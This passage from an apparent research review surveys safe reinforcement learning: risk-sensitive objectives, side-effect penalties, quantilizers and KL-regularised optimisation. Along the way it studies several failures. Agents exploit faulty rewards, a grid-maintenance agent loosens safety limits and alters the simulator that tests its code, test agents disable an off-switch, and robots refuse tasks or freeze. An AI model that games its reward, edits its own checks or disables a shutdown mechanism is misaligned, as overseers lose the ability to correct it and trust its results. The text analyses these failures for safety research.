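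The delivery robot's long route fails 10% of the time, but these failures would start to count only after 100 trips. By then, the robot would have got stuck about ten times and completed about 90 deliveries. The method thus counters the tendency to abandon a good route after early bad luck, but it allows some early failures.

Keramati and colleagues tested the method at α = 25% on a type 1 diabetes simulator, in which the agent chooses an insulin dose after each meal. They tuned it on one virtual patient and tested it on three others. The table shows the share of training episodes with dangerously low or high blood sugar, both for this method and for an agent that explores by sometimes choosing a random dose.

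| Patient | Random exploration | Optimistic exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

The optimistic agent had fewer accidents because it found a good policy sooner. Doing nothing is also unsafe in this task, since a patient who gets no insulin comes to harm. Keramati and colleagues call the reduction in accidents a side benefit and recommend the method only where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic. Optimism about untried actions is the wrong approach if a single trial can destroy the robot.

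In such cases, the designer can have another controller guide the agent's actions during exploration. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Local Guides* (Daoudi, Robu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that engineers have a controller that works in part of the environment, such as an emergency manoeuvre near a dangerous area, and a measure of how far to trust it in each state. The paper compares several ways to use this guide. The agent was safe from the start when the guide chose or shaped its actions, but not when the guide only modified the reward or the policy update, because the agent then had to learn from that signal first.

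However, when a guide takes over completely, the agent can do no better than the guide. Daoudi and colleagues therefore let the agent learn to adjust the guide's actions, so that it can improve on a mediocre guide. This approach requires much less than the mentor described earlier, who has to be able to act anywhere, but someone has to know in advance where the danger is.

### Legged robots

Robots that learn in simulation before moving to the real world avoid accidents during training. Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, this way. The controller takes a risk setting β together with the commanded speed, so an operator can make the robot more or less cautious while it walks. During training, the algorithm estimates the whole distribution of returns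 and distorts it according to β.

They tried CVaR and the Wang measure, which replaces the probability τ of a return at or below a given level with

g(τ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + β)

Positive values of β give bad outcomes more weight, and negative values give them less. At the ends of the training range, a 5% chance of a fall counts as 44% when β = 1.5 and as less than 0.1% when β = −1.5. Unlike CVaR, the measure can therefore also make a robot seek risk.

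On a simulated obstacle course, an operator sent the robot down steep stairs, over a 55 cm barrier and into an 85 cm pit.

| Obstacle | Risk-averse setting | Risk-seeking setting |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs | Descended safely every time | Fell in most cases |
| Barrier | Refused | Usually crossed, sometimes got stuck or fell |
| Pit | Refused | Stepped in every time, often crashed |

The risk-averse robot walked slowly, and the risk-seeking one was generally faster. On the stairs, caution prevented falls and the robot still completed the task. At the barrier and the pit, caution prevented falls because the robot did not try to cross. The same controller produced both behaviours, so the difference was whether the obstacle allowed a safe way through. Failing to cross is less of a problem at the barrier, because the operator can send the robot round it, but a controller that only follows speed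 commands cannot plan that detour itself.

The training reward may also encourage refusal. Schneider and colleagues added a reward for staying "alive", which a robot keeps earning while it stands safely in front of a barrier. They also penalised collisions according to the force of the impact and rewarded the robot for following commands, so whether it obeys or refuses depends on the balance of these terms as well as on β.

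Adjusting the reward terms alone is a possible alternative to a risk measure. In one comparison, the Wang measure was applied to the separate reward terms instead of the distribution of returns. Training failed when the measure's parameter was outside −0.25 to 0.25, compared with a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the main method. At a neutral setting, the main method's reward was about the same as ordinary PPO's (27.6 against 27.9), so learning the whole distribution did not make the robot noticeably worse at walking.

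Schneider and colleagues tested the physical ANYmal on steps of various heights. The robot refused a large step in the risk-averse setting and attempted it in the risk-seeking one. The hardware test did not cover the stairs or the pit, so the evidence that caution makes the robot descend safely, rather than merely refuse, comes from simulation. Showing on the physical robot, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of descents end in a fall would require about 300 descents without one.

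The robot's risk estimates also come from simulated ground and slips, so no setting of β protects it from a danger missing from the simulation.

*Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (2023) describes a controller that adjusts its own risk setting, without an operator. It measures the spread between the upper and lower quartiles of the predicted return and switches policy when this spread indicates danger. This could limit caution to the places that need it, if the estimated spread is reliable on unfamiliar ground.

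### Drones and robots among people

Small drones also need to vary their caution, because they are fragile and carry few sensors. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review, describes a drone that forecasts its own uncertainty and adjusts its CVaR level during flight. With only simple laser rangefinders, it flies fast in open space and slows among obstacles. According to the review, it succeeded more often than drones with a fixed policy. This suggests that a good risk level depends on where the agent is within a task as well as on the task itself.

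*Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter* (2026) counts any trial without a collision as a success, but it also measures average speed and path length, which would reveal if a drone had just hovered out of the way. In simulated corridors with obstacles moving at 1 to 5 metres per second, training with a map of predicted risk reduced near-collisions. A real drone has also flown through clutter using this method. These results support anticipating danger, but they are not evidence for a tail objective such as CVaR.

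*Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) presents a single agent for wheeled robots that learns policies for many risk levels at once, so an operator could adjust a robot's caution without retraining it. The agent performed better and more safely than ordinary and distributional agents in several simulated environments.

Adjusting the risk level may not stop a robot from being too passive in crowds. In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the "freezing robot" problem, in which a planner rates every way forward as unsafe and the robot stops or makes pointless detours, although a usable path exists. They argued that even accurate predictions of each person's movement would not solve the problem. Other researchers had blamed it on uncertainty about where pedestrians will be, which grows the further ahead the robot predicts. But if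 pedestrians walk one metre apart and the robot needs 1.2 metres to pass with a safety margin, a planner that assumes they will all keep to their paths finds no gap, even if it predicts their positions exactly.

Pedestrians make room for each other. Trautman and Krause accounted for this by predicting the movements of the robot and the people together. They tested their planner on recordings of people entering and leaving a building, where it did as well as the pedestrians or better. A planner that only reduced the uncertainty of its predictions remained far too cautious. However, recorded pedestrians cannot react to a robot, so the test could not show whether people would make room for one.

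The frozen robot may have a sensible objective and a planner that optimises it correctly, but its model of other people is wrong and makes waiting look like the best policy. Comparing idle and active policies inside that model would not reveal the error, because the model would predict collisions for the active ones. Lowering the robot's risk aversion would get it moving, but it would then move despite a high predicted chance of hitting someone, even in places where the prediction is correct.

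## Comparison with penalties on side effects

Suppose a robot can carry a parcel through a room by two paths. The short path always knocks over a vase and gives a return of 8, while the long path always spares the vase and gives a return of 6. The designer forgot to include the vase in the reward.

Both paths have zero variance, so the mean, certainty equivalent, CVaR and worst case are all 8 for the short path and all 6 for the long path. The robot therefore takes the short path and breaks the vase at any value of λ, β or α, just as it would use any reliable exploit of a faulty reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, note that penalising risk can keep an agent away from low-reward states, such as traps, but does not stop it from damaging its surroundings if the reward does not account for the damage.

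Making the robot cautious when it is uncertain about outcomes doesn't help either, because it can predict exactly what will happen to the vase. Inverse reward design could help if the vase was missing from the environment the designer had in mind. But as Krakovna and colleagues point out, that method assumes the stated reward is correct for the training environment. If the vase was in that environment and the designer overlooked it, the robot would treat the reward as evidence that she doesn't mind losing it.

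### Charging for lost options

An impact penalty charges the agent for changing the world, whether or not the designer thought of the change. After each action, the agent receives

r(s, a) − λ · d(s′, b)

where s′ is the new state, b is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures the difference and λ now sets the price of impact. Because this is a charge rather than a ban, a large reward can outweigh it. A robot that must break eggs to make an omelette can still make one.

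Krakovna and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, measure the difference by what the agent can still reach. Let R(x; y) be the chance of ever getting from state x to state y under the best policy for doing so. (A discounted version gives slower routes a lower value.) Relative reachability is the average loss over all states:

d(s′, b) = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max{ R(b; s) − R(s′; s), 0 }

A room with ten squares and a vase that is either whole or broken has 20 states. The baseline is the state that would have followed if the robot had stood still for that step. The robot can reach all 20 states from the baseline. Once it breaks the vase, it can reach only the ten in which the vase is broken, so d = 10/20 = 0.5. The robot can retrace any step on the long path, so that path incurs no penalty. The short path now scores 8 − 0.5λ, and the robot avoids breaking the vase once λ exceeds 4.

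A simpler measure checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline, so it penalizes breaking a hundred vases no more than breaking one. Relative reachability corrects this only in part. The first broken vase makes half the states unreachable and the second another quarter, so the penalty is 0.75 for two vases and just under 1 for a hundred. A robot that has already broken several vases therefore has little reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, which would need human feedback.

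Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the best discounted return it could earn on that goal after taking action a. Its reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

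where ∅ means doing nothing. The idea is that designers will correct a faulty reward once they notice the fault, so the agent should keep the ability to pursue the corrected one. An action that ruins many arbitrary goals will probably ruin that one too.

Suppose γ = 0.996 and the robot has two auxiliary goals, each with a reward of 1 per step. The first gives its reward when a step ends with the vase whole, and the second when a step ends with the robot at a window three squares ahead. The goals' values are 250 and 247 if the robot waits, and 0 and 248 if it steps forward and breaks the vase. The penalty for breaking the vase is therefore λ × (250 + 1)/497, or about 0.505λ. A harmless step towards the window has a penalty of 0.002λ, because the robot could then get there slightly sooner. With γ = 0.9, the penalty for the harmless step would be 0.047λ. Turner and colleagues likewise found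 that low discount factors led to high penalties for movement itself.

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. If an agent is about to be switched off, disabling the switch increases what it can achieve, so a penalty on losses alone would not penalize this. But according to Krakovna and colleagues, penalizing gains can also hinder changes that people want.

Both measures count only the agent's own options. If a robot locks a room and keeps the key, it loses almost none of its options, even though nobody else can enter.

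### The choice of baseline

Krakovna and colleagues tested different baselines on small grids. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent has an unrelated goal and can reach it equally fast with or without touching the dish. When the penalty compared the world with its starting state, eating the sushi counted as irreversible damage, so the agent took the dish off the belt.

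In another grid, the belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will break, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for lifting it off. One penalty tested here compares the actual world with one in which the agent had done nothing all episode. The vase breaks in that world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under most versions of this penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

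The stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, avoided both faults, but it needs a correction for delayed effects. When the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing for that step, so the comparison misses the damage. The correction is to compare two predicted futures, one after the action and one after waiting, which requires a model of the environment.

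Doing nothing is also a poor standard when it is dangerous. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) gives the example of an agent that is driving a car and might find that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive action. Krakovna and colleagues add that on a winding road the car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee inside it.

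Relative reachability and AUP both passed all three of Krakovna and colleagues' main tests when used with the stepwise baseline. However, the researchers chose each penalty's weight by trying eight values from 0.1 to 300 and keeping the one that best satisfied the designer's true preferences. The tests therefore show that a good weight exists, but a designer who could measure those preferences to find it would hardly need the penalty.

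Turner and colleagues ran five similar tests. AUP passed them all when the agent could plan with a model of the environment. The original form of relative reachability failed two. Its agent disabled an off-switch in one and put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt in the other. Turner and colleagues attribute these failures to its baseline and to the fact that it penalizes only losses, and they expect it to pass with the baseline and penalty they chose for AUP. When the agent had no model, AUP failed the off-switch test unless the penalty weight λ was above 1.

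When the penalty weight λ was above 1, the AUP agent never reached its goal in any test where doing so ended the episode. Every auxiliary goal was worth 0 once the episode ended, so the last step incurred a penalty of λ, which was larger than the reward of 1 for finishing.

The same happens in the room with the vase if delivering the parcel ends the episode. If we ignore the tiny penalties for ordinary steps, the long path scores 6 − λ, the short path 8 − 1.505λ and standing still 0. The robot breaks the vase when λ is below about 4, delivers the parcel without breaking it when λ is between about 4 and 6, and doesn't deliver the parcel when λ is above 6. The risk settings produced the same sequence of behaviours.

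Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent does something useful, to reduce the risk of deploying one that is not conservative enough. That works in this room because the robot switches from standing still to taking the long, careful path when λ falls below 6. If that path returned only 4, however, no value of λ would make the robot take it. The robot would stand still until λ fell to about 5.3 and then go straight through the vase.

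*Low impact agency* (2023), a review, concludes that even defining low impact remains difficult, let alone building an agent that has it.

### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to test side effects in a more complicated world. The agent moves around a grid that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell with exactly three comes to life. The agent earns reward for building patterns in marked squares or for removing red cells. Green patterns don't affect the reward, but a careless agent easily destroys them. The side-effect score compares the cells after an episode with those that would have been there if the agent had done nothing.

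During training, the agents received a penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state. They were then tested on 100 levels of each type. Some levels contained "spawners", which keep producing yellow cells at random. The table gives the average share of the task completed and the side-effect scores as a percentage of the maximum.

| Task | λ | Task completed | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
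|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, no spawners | 0 | 48% | 35% | – |
| | 1 | 42% | 21% | – |
| | 1.5 | 26% | 13% | – |
| Removing, with spawners | 0 | 76% | 28% | 9% |
| | 0.5 | 70% | 23% | 91% |
| | 1 | 29% | 10% | 87% |
| | 1.5 | 1% | 1% | 11% |

On the building task, raising λ from 0 to 1 cut side effects by 40% but the amount of work completed by only about 12%, so the agent became safer. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 cut both by 38%, as skipping 38% of its work at random would have done.

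When the grid contained spawners, the penalty caused new damage. It counted every new yellow cell as a change from the starting state, so the agent destroyed the yellow patterns to bring the grid closer to that state. The yellow score rose from 9%, roughly what random variation alone produces, to 91%.

In another task, the agent only had to find the exit. A penalty of just 0.1 reduced its success rate from 64% to 7%, while the side-effect score stayed about the same (62% and 65%). The agent became more passive but no safer. This agent had no memory and easily got stuck in loops even without a penalty, which probably made it unusually easy to disrupt.

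*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to earn this reward, then trained on its real task while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares the results with those of an agent trained by PPO without a penalty.

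| Task | Reward | Side effects, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Building, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Building, with spawners | 11% higher | 39% |
| Removing | About the same | About 75% |

A penalty can't raise the highest possible task reward, so the gains must come from better training. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happens to guide the agent towards useful behaviour, and the agent did learn faster once the penalty began. They also tried a starting-state penalty, which reduced side effects more than AUP on two of the tasks but earned less reward, and usually none with spawners.

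The size of the benefit is uncertain. In a separate set of runs on the first task with the same settings, AUP had just over half of PPO's side effects, rather than 28%, and earned 98% of PPO's reward. Turner and colleagues could not explain why four or eight auxiliary goals made the results worse, when more goals had helped in the small grids. They tested the agents on the same levels used for training. When every training episode used a new level, side effects tended to increase, though AUP still did better than PPO.

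The penalty weight also mattered here. The agent became more conservative with a final λ of 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values. This could be a failure of training, since Turner and colleagues write that an agent facing too large a penalty has no time to adapt its policy and avoids the penalty by doing nothing. Standing still scores zero, so if the agent trained at λ = 0.1 scored above zero when evaluated with λ = 1, that would reveal such a failure.

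*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting λ during operation instead of fixing it in advance. The method gives a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This should spare designers some guesswork, but a person or system still has to recognise those outcomes. An agent that does nothing might also satisfy the guarantee.

### Soft maximin

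Some researchers keep the task and the impact as separate objectives. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021), Vamplew, Foale and colleagues tested several ways for an agent to choose between actions scored on both. In one version, the agent first finds the actions that keep the expected impact within a threshold, then picks the one that is best for the task.

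Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas compared this threshold rule with a cautious curve. Their agent estimates its average future score x on each objective, transforms it and adds up the results. The transformation is

f(x) = ln(1 + x) if x > 0, and 1 − exp(−x) otherwise

Losses count far more than gains, so the worst-performing objective has the most influence, but the others still count. The approach is therefore called "soft maximin".

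If breaking the vase has an impact score of −1, the short path gets ln 9 + 1 − e = 0.48 and the long path gets ln 7 = 1.95, so the robot spares the vase. Adding the raw scores would give 7 for the short path and 6 for the long one, so the robot would break it. Even with the curve, the robot would break the vase if the impact had no score of its own, because it would then compare ln 9 with ln 7.

The curve resembles a risk-averse utility function, but it applies to averages, so an action with a guaranteed impact of −1 scores the same as one with an even chance of 0 or −2. The experiment therefore compares two ways of combining a task with an impact score, and provides little evidence about whether CVaR or a similar objective could replace an impact penalty.

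The clearest difference appeared in a task called BreakableBottles. The agent carries bottles along a row of five squares, earning 25 for each delivery and losing 1 per step. If it carries two at once, it has a 10% chance, on each square between the ends, of dropping and breaking one. The impact score falls when a bottle is on the floor. A hidden performance measure subtracts 50 for every bottle left there.

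The curve and the threshold rule reached the same final performance in BreakableBottles and in two of the three other tasks. The curve did better during learning on BreakableBottles. In some runs, the threshold agent stopped improving at deliveries around episode 2,000 and only caught up around episode 4,000. Smith and colleagues think that the agent's random exploration made every route to completing the task look too risky. As exploration faded, the agent started delivering again. This passivity was a failure of learning, and the curve reduced it. In the remaining task, which involved pushing a box out of the way, the threshold rule did better overall.

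Smith and colleagues also compared their curve with an older one that uses −exp(−x) for gains as well as losses. Raising an objective from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.007 on the older curve and 0.61 on theirs. In a foraging task with an extra resource that never ran down, their agent collected more of that resource with very little loss of the others. With the older curve, the agent gave up useful work and gained almost no extra protection.

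*An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) examines two further difficulties that chance causes for agents with several objectives. These agents choose each action without regard to how the whole episode turns out, and errors in their estimates can lead them to choose the wrong action.

### Combining the two kinds of caution

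A risk-averse objective accounts for harm that the reward includes, while an impact penalty penalizes lost options even when the reward leaves them out. The table applies each to four cases.

| Harm | Example | Risk-averse objective | Impact penalty | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, in the reward | Vase always breaks and costs 5 | Avoids it, as a risk-neutral agent would | Charges for it again | No added protection |
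| Chancy, in the reward | 5% risk of a crash costing 50 | Gives it extra weight | Adds its average impact | Slightly more idling |
| Certain, outside the reward | Vase always breaks at no cost | No response | Charges in full | Same as the penalty alone |
| Chancy, outside the reward | Vase breaks on 5% of trips at no cost | No response | Charges 5% of the full amount on average | Can protect the vase |

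Combining risk aversion with a side-effect penalty helps most when the harm is both uncertain and missing from the reward. For example, relative reachability with λ = 5 subtracts 2.5 for a broken vase. If the vase breaks on only 5% of trips, the average penalty is 0.125, and the short path still scores higher than the long one, 7.875 to 6. Applying CVaR to the original return doesn't help, because the short path always returns 8. But if the designer applies CVaR to the return after the penalty, the short path scores 8 − 0.125/α when α is at least 0.05, and 5.5 when α is smaller. At any α below 0.0625, the robot therefore takes the long path and avoids the risk to the vase.

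This works only if the robot receives the penalty when the vase breaks. AUP calculates its penalty from expected values before the outcome is known. With the two goals used earlier and λ = 5, the penalty would be about 0.14 on every trip, whether or not the vase broke. The penalised return would barely vary, so using CVaR instead of the mean would make almost no difference.

When the reward already counts the harm, combining the two methods mainly makes the agent more passive. Suppose a crash in the yard wrecks the delivery robot, leaving it able to reach almost no other state. With λ = 5, relative reachability adds about 5 to the loss of 50. If the long route is closed, the robot then stays in its dock at any α below 0.325, compared with 0.30 without the penalty. The change is small because the added penalty is small relative to the loss of 50. With λ = 50, the robot would stay in its dock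 at any α below 0.55.

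## Comparison with agents that optimise less hard

Risk aversion and impact penalties change how an agent scores its options, but the agent still looks for the highest-scoring one. This is dangerous when the score has a loophole. Suppose the delivery robot's reward comes from a scanner that counts parcels, and parking under the scanner makes it count the same parcel repeatedly. The trick gives a return of 100 every time. Parking there also blocks the building's only emergency exit, a harm that the designer would put at 1,000 on the same scale but left out of the reward.

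As with the vase, the outcome is certain, so every risk-averse objective gives the trick its full value of 100. A genuine trip can score at most 10, so the robot parks beneath the scanner at every value of λ, β and α.

Caution can even make a loophole more attractive. If the trick returned only 5, a risk-neutral robot would cross the yard instead, for a mean return of 7. Under CVaR at α = 0.2, the yard scores −5 and the long route 2, so the cautious robot would use the trick.

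Risk aversion discourages unreliable exploits. If the trick failed on 20% of days with a return of −50, its mean would still be 70, but its CVaR at α = 0.2 would be −50. This protection disappears once the robot learns to do the trick reliably. Pessimism over candidate rewards would help only if some candidate included the blocked exit.

### Satisficers and quantilizers

A satisficer accepts any option whose expected score reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 5, the yard, the long route and the scanner trick all qualify, and the definition gives the agent no reason to avoid the trick. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which introduces work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, adds the objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since that is a very effective way to reach a threshold.

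Taylor proposed the quantilizer instead. It starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the choices of human operators, and ranks those actions by proxy reward. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often the operators choose each action. Let D(a) be the probability that the operators choose action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. Keeping a fraction q of the distribution and rescaling it to add up to 1 multiplies each probability by at most 1/q, so

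Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

For any harm h(a) that is never negative, it follows that

E_Q[h] = Σ Q(a)·h(a) ≤ Σ D(a)·h(a)/q = E_D[h]/q

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the operators. The proof uses no information about h, so the bound also holds for harms that nobody thought of.

Suppose the operators use the scanner trick on 0.1% of days, perhaps by parking carelessly. The table shows how often each agent picks each option. The true value is the proxy reward minus the hidden harm.

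| Who chooses | Trick | Yard | Long route | Dock | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 0.1% | 4.9% | 75% | 20% | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Quantilizer, q = 80% | 0.125% | 6.1% | 93.8% | 0% | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 1% | 49% | 50% | 0% | 7.0 | −3.0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 16.3 | −83.7 |
| CVaR, α = 20% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100 | −900 |

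At q = 10%, the quantilizer uses the trick on 1% of days, the most the bound allows. The best setting here is q = 80%, which removes the idle days and otherwise changes little. Optimising less hard does not make this robot passive, because the operators it copies usually deliver the parcel.

### When the proxy does record the disaster

Now suppose someone repairs the scanner, so the trick no longer works. The main danger is a crash in the yard, which the proxy reward records as −50. At α = 20%, the CVaR robot takes the long route every day and never crashes. The 10% quantilizer ranks options by their mean, which favours the yard, so it still crosses the yard on 49% of days. It crashes on about 2.5% of days, ten times as often as the operators.

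A designer can combine the two methods by using CVaR instead of the mean to rank the operators' choices. With the faulty scanner back in place, a 10% quantilizer that ranks by CVaR at α = 20% uses the trick on 1% of days, takes the long route on the other 99% and never crosses the yard. The bound on hidden harm still applies, because it holds for any ranking.

The combination works because the methods limit different things, although their mathematics is nearly the same. The opponent in CVaR, described earlier, can multiply the probabilities of outcomes by up to 1/α. A quantilizer gets the best average proxy reward that it can by multiplying the probabilities of trusted actions by up to 1/q:

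max { E_Q[U] : Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a }

where U is the proxy reward. With CVaR, the reweighting is an imaginary one that the agent prepares for, while a quantilizer really does change how often it takes each action.

The similarity also gives a tighter safety bound. A quantilizer's expected hidden harm can't exceed the average harm of the most harmful fraction q of the operators' choices, which is the CVaR of the harm. For example, if every choice does a harm of 1, this bound limits a 10% quantilizer's expected harm to 1, while the looser bound allows 10.

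### Where the guarantee weakens

The guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution. Showing with 95% confidence that the operators use the trick on fewer than 0.1% of days would require watching them for about 3,000 days without seeing it once. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, but leaves open how to estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable risk.

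The proof also assumes that the proxy leaves out only harms. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends it to actions that may also do good that the proxy does not record, up to a limit c. The guaranteed performance then falls by (1/q − 1)·c, or 9c at q = 10%. For example, if the operators keep the robot in its dock on some days so that technicians can check its brakes, the 80% quantilizer drops those days because the proxy gives them no credit. If there is no limit on unrecorded good or harm, only exact imitation of the operators keeps a guarantee.

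Repeated choices raise the risk further. Over 100 days, the operators have a 10% chance of using the trick at least once, compared with 63% for the 10% quantilizer. A quantilizer can increase the risk much more if it picks each step of a plan separately. Suppose the trick takes three unusual moves in a row and the operators make each one 10% of the time, so they complete it in 0.1% of episodes. If these moves rank highest at every step, a 10% quantilizer makes all three every time. Each step can multiply the probability by 10, for a total factor of 1,000, just as the opponent's factors multiply under dynamic CVaR. Quantilizing over whole plans keeps the factor at 10, but the designer then needs a trusted distribution of whole plans.

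The cap on reweighting applies to good actions too. If the operators would think of a brilliant new delivery method once in a million days, a 10% quantilizer would use it at most once in 100,000 days. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, similarly argues that a model trained to imitate people is unlikely to take over the world but also unlikely to solve quantum chemistry.

The essay suggests building a quantilizer by sampling n actions from the imitation model and using the highest-scoring one. This is simple, but picking out a one-in-a-thousand action takes about 1,000 samples. With that many samples, a rare bad imitation, such as an AI pretending to be a helpful biologist, is also more likely to turn up. In the comments on a 2026 Forethought essay about risk-averse AI, one of the proposal's authors called training a quantilizer an open problem.

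Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. In another, a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers to increase its score. The third rewarded a car for being far to the right, so it stayed on a hill instead of driving to the finish.

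The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring human demonstrations, and earned more true reward than the reinforcement learner on all three tasks. However, only the 1% quantilizer on the hopping task did substantially better than plain imitation, and quantilizing did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One of these was pinball, the only task that met the conditions of Taylor's guarantee. A lack of data may explain the pinball result, since the best 1% of the 380 recorded games is only about four.

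### Penalties for drifting from a reference policy

Developers of language models use a related form of mild optimisation. They charge the agent for drifting from a reference policy π₀:

maximise E[U] − λ · KL(π, π₀)

where λ now sets the price of drift. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each action by an amount proportional to exp(U/λ). This mirrors exponential utility, whose imaginary opponent multiplies probabilities by an amount proportional to exp(−βx).

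Unlike a quantilizer, this penalty doesn't cap how much more likely any single action can become. If the operators' choices are the reference and λ = 20, the robot uses the scanner trick on 11% of days. If the trick's reward were 200 instead of 100, the robot would use it on 95% of days, while the 10% quantilizer would still use it on 1%. In this example, the robot's true value is below the operators' 3.3 for every λ.

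How well the penalty works depends on how often the proxy is badly wrong. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study proxies with heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger. Suppose an error larger than t has probability 1/t² under the reference policy. An agent can then raise the chance of an error above a million from one in a trillion to one in 10,000. This adds at least 100 to its average proxy reward, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of less than 0.002. The agent can therefore earn a very high proxy reward while doing no more real good than the reference policy.

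If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes the agent's true performance grow without limit. With slightly stronger assumptions about the tails, Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for an agent that picks at random among options above a rising threshold. A quantilizer picks this way as q shrinks, so these results apply to it too. Two small language reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but they expect the errors of such models to depend on the true value.

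Another weakness is that the reference policy is often an imitation of people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that a careful imitator in an unfamiliar situation must give some probability to actions that people would never take. An agent can exploit this while staying close to the imitator. They prove that after any simple event that has never happened before, a policy with nearly the highest possible reward can be within a small KL divergence of an idealised imitator. More training data barely helps, because simple new events keep occurring. In an experiment with a language model, they found a similar effect that was bad but not catastrophic. A quantilizer built on the same imitator would have the same problem. The paper proposes an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, but nobody can yet run the ideal version.

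*Correlated Proxies* (2024) bases its penalty on the χ² divergence, which rises much faster than KL when an agent makes a rare action common. It also compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, instead of comparing only their choices in each state. The difference matters because a slight change in steering can take a car to places that the reference policy never visits. If the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r under the reference policy, then

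true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

with both gains in standard deviations. In the paper's experiments, penalties on visits led to higher true reward than penalties on individual choices.

The same bound shows how good a proxy must be before a designer can safely optimise it harder. For a quantilizer that makes a single choice, χ² is 1/q − 1. With a normally distributed proxy, the bound guarantees an improvement over the trusted distribution only if the correlation r is above 0.60 at q = 50%, 0.81 at q = 10% and 0.96 at q = 1%. In the delivery example, the rare but very harmful trick makes r −0.77, so the bound guarantees no improvement.

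*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, counts an agent as reward hacking when it optimises a correlated proxy and earns less true reward than the reference policy. This standard favours passivity only if the reference policy is passive.

### Capability and the wrong objective

A proxy reward that works well for today's agents might fail with much more capable agents. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents that know their environment perfectly and maximise a proxy reward that depends only on outcomes. In one example, an agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It also alters the simulator that tests its code. The proxy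 reward rises while the risk of a huge blackout grows.

Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. One is the best performance of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes, such as a robot that falls over and lies there. The other is the performance of a highly capable agent that pursues an arbitrary goal, which they expect to be far worse. Performance below a threshold V between the two counts as catastrophic. To reach V, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

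(1/p) · KL( coin with bias V, coin with bias ε )

Here p is the highest average chance with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. The small number ε is the mean true reward from pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus half that reward's standard deviation.

The size of the bound depends heavily on these numbers. With V = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and p equal to one in a million, it is about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one safe outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions because most outcomes won't be achievable.

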